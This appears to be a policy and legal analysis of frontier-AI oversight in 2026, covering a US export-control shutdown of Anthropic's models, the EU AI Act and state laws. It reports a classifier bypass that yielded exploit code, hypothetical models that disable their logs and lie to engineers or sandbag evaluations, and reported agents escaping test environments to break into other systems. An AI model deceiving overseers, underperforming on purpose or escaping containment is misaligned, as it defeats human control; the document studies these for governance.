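The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that a foreign military or spy agency could also use. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number. It can also require a license for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

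"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for a jet engine part. A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a Californian firm shows controlled drawings to a French engineer in its own office, this counts as an export to France, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born.

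BIS normally adds an item to its list by publishing a rule. An "is informed" letter, like the one NVIDIA received in 2022, is quicker because it immediately and privately imposes a license requirement on one company. Such letters often precede broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

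In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models to the control list through a regulation called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as a policy of not enforcing the rule, so the listing may technically have survived, but BIS was not applying it in June 2026.

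### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, to help them defend networks. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack.

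Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with Lutnick's letter on Friday afternoon. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

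Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which was based on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

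The license requirement was much broader than the second ground. It covered every foreign person, from a Canadian paralegal to a Russian intelligence officer. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists releasing the models to foreigners inside the United States among the transfers that Lutnick restricted. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

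The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off everyone.

### How serious was the safeguard failure?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were the last resort.

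Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material. Many weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

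Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government has published nothing comparable. If a much weaker model that anyone can use will produce the same code, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners does not keep the code from them. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. An official who learned of a bypass within three days of release might reasonably have worried that a more determined attacker would find a wider one. That worry would justify more testing of the safeguards, and perhaps a short pause during it, but it is a weaker reason for a worldwide order with no end date.

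Some people doubted that the bypass was the real reason. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports two rival explanations: that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, or that the administration was continuing the fight over military use that began with the Pentagon contract. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). That ruling makes retaliation more plausible, but it concerned a different department and dispute.

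Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the letter, and for the names of the offices and contractors that had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had applied the same standard to every model (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). When a member asked Kessler in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. He did not say that CAISI had tested Amazon's finding before the letter went out. CAISI had roughly 30 staff, by Rasser's count, and about a day to work, so it could hardly have done much.

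### How access returned

Access came back in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Lutnick added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

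On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" they now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

The public accounts mention these tests before the return:

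| Who tested | When | What they examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms | Weeks before the June 9 release | Whether people could get around Fable 5's safeguards |
| Amazon | Before June 12 | The same |
| Anthropic | June 12–30 | Whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done; whether the new classifier worked |
| CAISI | By June 30 | The old and the new safeguards |
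| BIS | By June 30 | "Diversion risks", by a method it has not described |

According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, that fits poorly with the emergency that had shut the models down.

All the tests whose subject is known concern what a user can get out of the model. So do the standards that Anthropic proposed afterwards. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how bad a given bypass is, based on four criteria:

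1. how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how much work the attacker still has to do;
4. how easily others could find the technique.

The scale could have been useful on June 12. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. But the scale could not rate a model that attacked a network without anyone prompting it, because there would be no bypass to score.

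Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can run "independent capability evaluations" and test the safeguards before release. The company does not mention tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Officials could probably run such tests anyway, unless the detailed terms prevent it.

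### The question that export law raises

Both of Lutnick's legal grounds concern a transfer, so an official who relies on them has to ask what a foreign recipient could gain from the item and whether that would harm national security. For Fable 5, the question became whether a foreigner could prompt the model into giving dangerous help despite its safeguards.

The order restricted access by nationality, although the danger a user poses does not depend on it. On its face, it left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 while barring a British engineer whose job was to repair its safeguards. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could keep the researchers needed for that repair away from the model. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading laboratories at up to 70% and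 conclude that such a ban locks out most of the engineers. That conclusion is overstated, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the order did not apply. The order still affected enough people for Lutnick to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff in his second letter.

The rule on deemed exports lets BIS regulate internal deployment in some cases, which most of the other borrowed authorities don't allow. The Ohio company whose model switches off its own monitoring software sells nothing abroad, so if all its engineers are American, BIS has no export to regulate. If the company hires an engineer from Portugal, the model becomes no more dangerous, but her access to the weights may now count as an export to Portugal, and BIS could require a license for it.

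Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* suggests that AI companies manage this risk with technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. A plan for an AI developer would include comprehensive logs of how staff use internal models. The logs are meant to catch foreign employees receiving controlled information, but a model that deleted or falsified its logs would also put the company in breach of the plan. Anyone who checked the logs properly might therefore discover this behavior by accident.

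The law also has a more direct connection to loss of control. Lutnick's letter covered sending the models out of the United States "in any manner". If Fable 5 had copied its own weights to a server in Frankfurt, a controlled item would have reached a foreign country without a license. Anthropic could have been liable even if it had sent nothing itself, because civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning it does not require intent. Just Security argues that a developer would not automatically be excused because a user tricked its model. It is not obvious that a model acting on its own would be a better excuse. On this reading, BIS had good reason to ask whether the models could copy themselves and whether they were inclined to, but nothing in the public record suggests that it asked.

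### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Customers use Fable 5 by sending it text over the internet. The weights stay on the servers, and customers receive only the answers. Whether Lutnick could require a license for this depends on what counts as the exported item, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

Export control law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself and a foreign employee who can copy them has received it. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have required Anthropic to cut those customers off.

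A second possibility is the model's answers. If someone in Moscow asks for attack code and receives it, information has crossed a border, and some such information is "necessary" to develop or use tools that BIS already controls. The Law Reform Institute tested a similar idea under the State Department's separate rules for arms exports. It asked models from four leading American developers for technical information about several kinds of weapons and equipment. Even with straightforward questions, every model produced information that an expert judged likely to be export-controlled in at least one category. The testers took their standard of success from the regulations, checking whether an answer fell into a controlled category. They did not build anything to see if the answer was right, which a biosecurity or weapons specialist would probably want to know first.

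Lutnick required a license for the models by name instead of relying on individual answers. As Harvard Law Review notes, he did not say which controlled items the models' answers could help with. Fable 5 mostly wrote ordinary text and code, and very little of that can be controlled technology.

The remaining theory is that access itself counts as an export, and only this theory is broad enough to cover the order Lutnick wrote. BIS's past statements count against it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Harvard Law Review also draws a comparison with compiled programs, the versions that computers run. The regulations do not treat giving a compiled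 program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. A foreign laboratory that does this well gets something like the technology without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese laboratories doing it. But a lawyer in Toronto who asks about case law isn't distilling anything, and the comparison with compiled programs suggests that a laborious route to the technology isn't enough.

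Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking skills provide a public basis for fearing what foreign military intelligence could do with them. But the order as written probably went beyond the regulations. A letter limited to users in the listed countries, or to requests for attack code, would have been much easier to defend.

### The lawsuit

No judge has decided the question. Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which builds litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). Besides its claim about informational materials, Legion argued under the major questions doctrine that Congress had never clearly authorized the executive to regulate AI in this way.

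Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Even if the order was unlawful, it may have achieved what Lutnick wanted, because Anthropic negotiated restored access faster than most courts hear a case.

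### The Remote Access Security Act

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 (CM Trade Law (2026)). The bill would address the gap in the law by letting BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. Its sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

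Lutnick's critics cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power in June. The bill is fair evidence of what most of the House believed, but courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and the government could argue that the House only wanted to remove a doubt.

Versions of the bill differ in how they treat AI hazards. The text the House passed in 2024 listed dangers from foreigners' remote access, according to U.S. Congress records. One was the training of AI models that could "permit the evasion of human control or oversight of automated systems" through deception, which is nearly the same wording as President Biden's 2023 order. A Senate version from December 2025 mentions the training of systems that evade human oversight, according to Sen. McCormick's office (2025).

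The 2026 House text has no list. BIS could act whenever the Commerce Secretary determines that using an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*). The Secretary could call model deception such a risk, but nothing in the statute would prompt a Secretary who wasn't already worried about deception to consider it. Prompting officials to consider a hazard is the main practical value of naming it in a law. In either version, the user would have to be foreign, so the bill would not cover a model that deceives its American operators in an American data center.

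The bill would have given Lutnick's order a stronger legal basis, though he would still have had to show that the models were items under the act. Lawler tried in June to add the bill to a larger House bill (Lawler, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

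OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened the model to around 20 organizations, after sharing their names with the government and getting feedback. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process as a "long-term default" but called it the best route to a wide release within weeks. The White House cleared the wide release after technical testing and talks with executives, and the launch was set for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

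The government has not described its tests. Officials spoke of security, and a source told Axios that they had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Much of OpenAI's own announcement is also about security. In tests on two web browsers, the flagship version, Sol, found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for ways around its safeguards.

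OpenAI also ran at least one test that export law gave it no reason to run, which measured how well a model can control its written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning partly to check whether the model is planning something it should not, and a model that can control it could more easily hide such plans. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that when the reasoning ran to 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, Sol controlled it as instructed in 1.3% of cases. That rate is still low, but it is about three times its predecessor's 0.4%.

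### Is voluntary review now a licensing system?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these events together turned voluntary review into licensing, though no single step did. He says they let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly, but he objects that Trump can do it in secret and without authority from Congress.

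People of quite different politics have described the result as a licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called it an "informal" one, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

The administration can point to Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing. OpenAI described its own cooperation as voluntary. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar letter cannot explain all of the company's cooperation. The administration could also say that it restricted two exceptionally capable models for a few weeks each, then let the public have them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding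 our security" (Fortune (2026)).

Kessler undercut much of this defense in July. A congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary program. Kessler replied that developers had learned what could happen if they ignored the order's review process, because BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Companies will not regard the process as optional after hearing this from the official who runs export controls.

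Conner is therefore right about the effect, at least for models as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The comparison with licensing even makes the government's process look slightly fairer than it was, because an applicant for an ordinary license can usually find out the criteria and appeal a refusal. OpenAI had no published criteria and no way to appeal. But the evidence for a lasting system is only one letter, one request and Kessler's warning, and the legal threat behind them might not hold up if a company sued and saw the case through to the end.

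Rasser would separate judging whether a model is dangerous from having the power to act on that judgment, which the June episode mixed up. He wants Congress to create an agency that could check a specific claim about a model within 72 hours, order a temporary remedy in proportion to the danger, and give its reasons in writing within 30 days. For a narrow bypass, the remedy might be a patch and some monitoring, which is close to what Anthropic eventually did.

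The informal system also affects which tests developers expect to face. BIS can most credibly threaten a letter over abilities that a foreign military would want, so developers have the most reason to prepare for hacking tests. If a company shared its hacking results but refused to let officials study whether its model deceives its operators, BIS would have to explain how the refusal made diversion to a foreign spy agency more likely.

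Officials do not have to follow the statute as closely in a negotiation. While its best models were offline, Anthropic would probably have agreed to almost any reasonable test, including one for model deception. Nothing in its published commitments suggests that Lutnick asked for a deception test.

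## Market law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, was written specifically for AI. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess risks including loss of control. No American authority described so far imposes both requirements. But the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate trade between member states, so the duties usually apply only to companies that offer their products in Europe.

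### Why the trigger is a market

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and none of them is a general power over dangerous technology. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national laws with common rules so that the internal market works better. (A second basis, Article 16, concerns personal data and supports the Act's limits on some police uses of AI.)

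EU judges enforce the limits of this power. In 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The judges held that the predecessor of Article 114 was not a general power to regulate the market, and that banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade. They also accepted that public health may be a decisive aim of a law that does remove barriers to trade. The EU can therefore use Article 114 against almost any hazard, as long as the law also removes such barriers.

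The Act's wording reflects its basis in market law. Its first stated purpose is "to improve the functioning of the internal market". The usual trigger for its obligations is "placing on the market", meaning the first time a company makes a system or model available in the EU, even for free. Even the definition of systemic risk requires "a significant impact on the Union market". Serious effects on public health or safety are one way to have such an impact, so the definition covers a risk of mass poisoning as a form of market impact.

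EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) groups the Act with laws in South Korea and Vietnam that regulate AI "through a product-safety lens". This approach helps evaluation because, under product-safety law, manufacturers are normally expected to test a product before selling it. The approach helps less when the manufacturer is the product's only user.

### Military, security and research exemptions

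Article 2 exempts AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU leaves national security to its member states, whereas American presidents found it easiest to act when they could point to a military need or a foreign enemy. The Act still covers a public chatbot if its developer also sells it to an army, but it doesn't cover a system built only for a defense ministry, even if that system deceives the soldiers who operate it.

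Article 2 also has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, quotes the other, under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the second exemption as covering research, development and prototyping.

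This rule makes sense for a university that trains a small model and never gives it to anyone. But before release, a frontier developer may be running its most capable model with the fewest safeguards.

The exemption for testing before release does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into a real company is not undergoing such a trial if its developer never meant it to leave the laboratory.

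### What developers of the largest models must test

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission can also designate models itself. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of systemic risks.

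The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. Before that date, it depended on developers' consent. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine. One statute gives the AI Office powers over testing, reporting, access and release, while American officials have had to look for each power in a different law.

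The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives much more detail than Article 55 about which tests to run. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception among the possible sources.

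Signatories must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, so they need behavior tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that each evaluation must address a specific risk, follow a high scientific standard and match the way people will use the model. The methods include red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model.

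The Code also covers the hypothetical model that hides its hacking skill by scoring 9 out of 40 instead of 31. It requires testers to use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them during an evaluation, and gives "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, as an example. A signatory that recorded the 9 without checking for sandbagging would struggle to show that it had followed the Code.

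The Code binds only its signatories, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every developer. A company that hasn't signed must still carry out the evaluations in Article 55, but it can try to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

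### How much testing the AI Office can demand

EU law also limits what the AI Office can require, through the principle of proportionality. A measure must be suitable for its aim, must be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and must not cost clearly more than it is worth. Mougan and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, apply this to tests for finding and exploiting software flaws. They compare three:

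- HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help probably could not carry out a real attack.
- BountyBench has more realistic and varied tasks, but takes more work to set up.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most diverse set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

The AI Office might require only the first test unless there were signs of higher risk. This saves effort when a model really is bad at hacking. But a model that fails the first test on purpose could end the process before anyone runs the more demanding ones. Mougan and colleagues say that the failure must be convincing and unambiguous, and a careful tester might not accept a failure until she had ruled out sandbagging. That may require intrusive access to the model's written reasoning or weights, for example, and the AI Office would have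 to justify that burden.

### When the duties begin

The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Several parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

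The Act exempts development before release, which is hard to reconcile with duties that begin with training. The most natural explanation is that a developer planning to sell a model must evaluate it first, as a carmaker must crash-test a car before selling it. On this reading, the developer needs no permission to train the model, but once it releases the model, the AI Office can ask what it did beforehand, and an earlier failure to test becomes punishable. If the developer never releases the model, the AI Office needs some other event to justify acting.

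The Code also sets no clear date for fully assessing a model that never goes on the market. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, signatories run lighter evaluations at intervals, and these need not meet the Code's detailed standards, which include the rule on sandbagging.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose the Lisbon company from the cloud-computing example decides not to sell anything. Its engineers use the model every day to write software and run the company's network. The model still disables its activity records and lies to the engineers about it. The model is also large enough for the Act to presume it poses systemic risk.

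A lawyer for the AI Office could argue that Article 55 applies, in three steps.

1. The model and the interface around it together form an AI system. A company puts a system "into service" when it supplies it for its own use in the EU, so the engineers' daily work is enough. Apollo Research likewise argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally.
2. Article 55 concerns models, and the definition of putting into service mentions only systems. But Recital 97, in the preamble, treats a developer's model as placed on the market if the developer builds it into a system of its own and puts that into service.
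3. The same recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

This is a respectable argument, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also concludes that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The argument's weakness is that its second and third steps depend on a recital. Judges use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the articles. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" and says experts have not settled what the AI Office may do about a model before its release.

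The company's best defense would be that the model is a research project. That is unconvincing while the model runs the company's network, because research is then not its sole purpose. The defense is stronger if the engineers use the model only to design its successor. But a model that deceives the people building its successor is one of the more worrying cases of loss of control, so the research exemption may best fit the models that most need testing.

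The Ohio company, which keeps its similar model for its own American engineers, is outside the Act. That might change if it hired an engineer in Dublin, Ireland. The Act also covers foreign developers whose systems produce output "used in the Union", and Apollo Research suggests this could include output a developer gives to its staff in the EU. But this rule covers AI systems, so it would not clearly require the model evaluations in Article 55.

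Even if the Act applied to an internal model, the AI Office's strongest remedy would be of little use. The office can order a company to take a model off the market, but the Lisbon model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut one model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out other measures, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

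### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2. That month it sent its first formal information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

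The requests concerned security, independent external testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission could ask directly about loss of control, without presenting it as a question about a foreign buyer or a misled customer.

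*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. The companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies information requests.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.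 The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had affected customers in the EU.

Scannell seems right about "put into service". A company puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied these agents to the organizations they attacked. The official's distinction makes practical sense, but Article 2 uses release as the dividing line and does not mention escape.

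The Commission has a better argument if a model that escaped was already on sale, or went on sale later. Its developer then had to carry out a risk assessment that covered loss of control, and the escape is evidence about the quality of that assessment. People familiar with the matter described a broader argument to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. For a model that was never released, the AI Office would probably still need Recital 97. This matters for OpenAI because, according to its technical report as Andrš quotes it, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

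The Commission has already applied the Act's reporting duty to an escape during testing. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about a May incident in which OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

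### Inherited language in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have a law like Article 55. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, they searched official texts for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, noted where a search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check the results. The 101 documents they collected include guidance, strategies and unpassed bills as well as laws.

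For provisions on assessing systemic risk, they also recorded which risks the text named:

| Risk | Provisions |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-cutting risks | 29 |
| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Democracy or manipulation of society | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| CBRN | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

One provision can name several risks, so the rows overlap. The gap between 21 and 11 is more striking because the study's method favored the two risks with 11. A text about AI in general could be included just for addressing loss of control or CBRN, while one about fundamental rights had to meet a stricter test. But the study left out defense and national-security law, where a government might well put its rules on weapons.

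Only five of the provisions on loss of control apply to a model before release, and all five are in EU documents. Schwab and colleagues found that duties to assess risk elsewhere mostly concern fundamental rights and general harm to society, in language inherited from data protection. European data-protection law requires companies to assess the effects of risky uses of personal data on people's rights. An official who adapts that requirement for AI will naturally ask whose rights a system affects, but a model that hides its hacking skill from its developer may not have violated anyone's rights yet.

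Existing reporting systems can be similarly narrow. In South Korea, the study found only one reporting provision, in voluntary guidelines under which financial companies send reports through the financial regulator's usual incident system. Schwab and colleagues warn that existing systems may not require an AI incident to be reported if it involves no leak of personal data, service failure or suspicious payment.

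A government can use a legal power that was not created for AI to require checks for model deception. The Australian state of New South Wales uses its ordinary control over its own agencies to make them follow an AI assessment framework. Under the framework, agencies check whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation.

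## Laws written for frontier AI: state statutes and bills in Congress

American states have a general power to protect health and safety, so a state legislature can pass a law about almost any AI hazard unless the Constitution or federal law prevents it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for frontier AI developers. All three laws list a model evading control as a hazard and require developers to report some cases of model deception.

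Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

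### What counts as a catastrophe

The three texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

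1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

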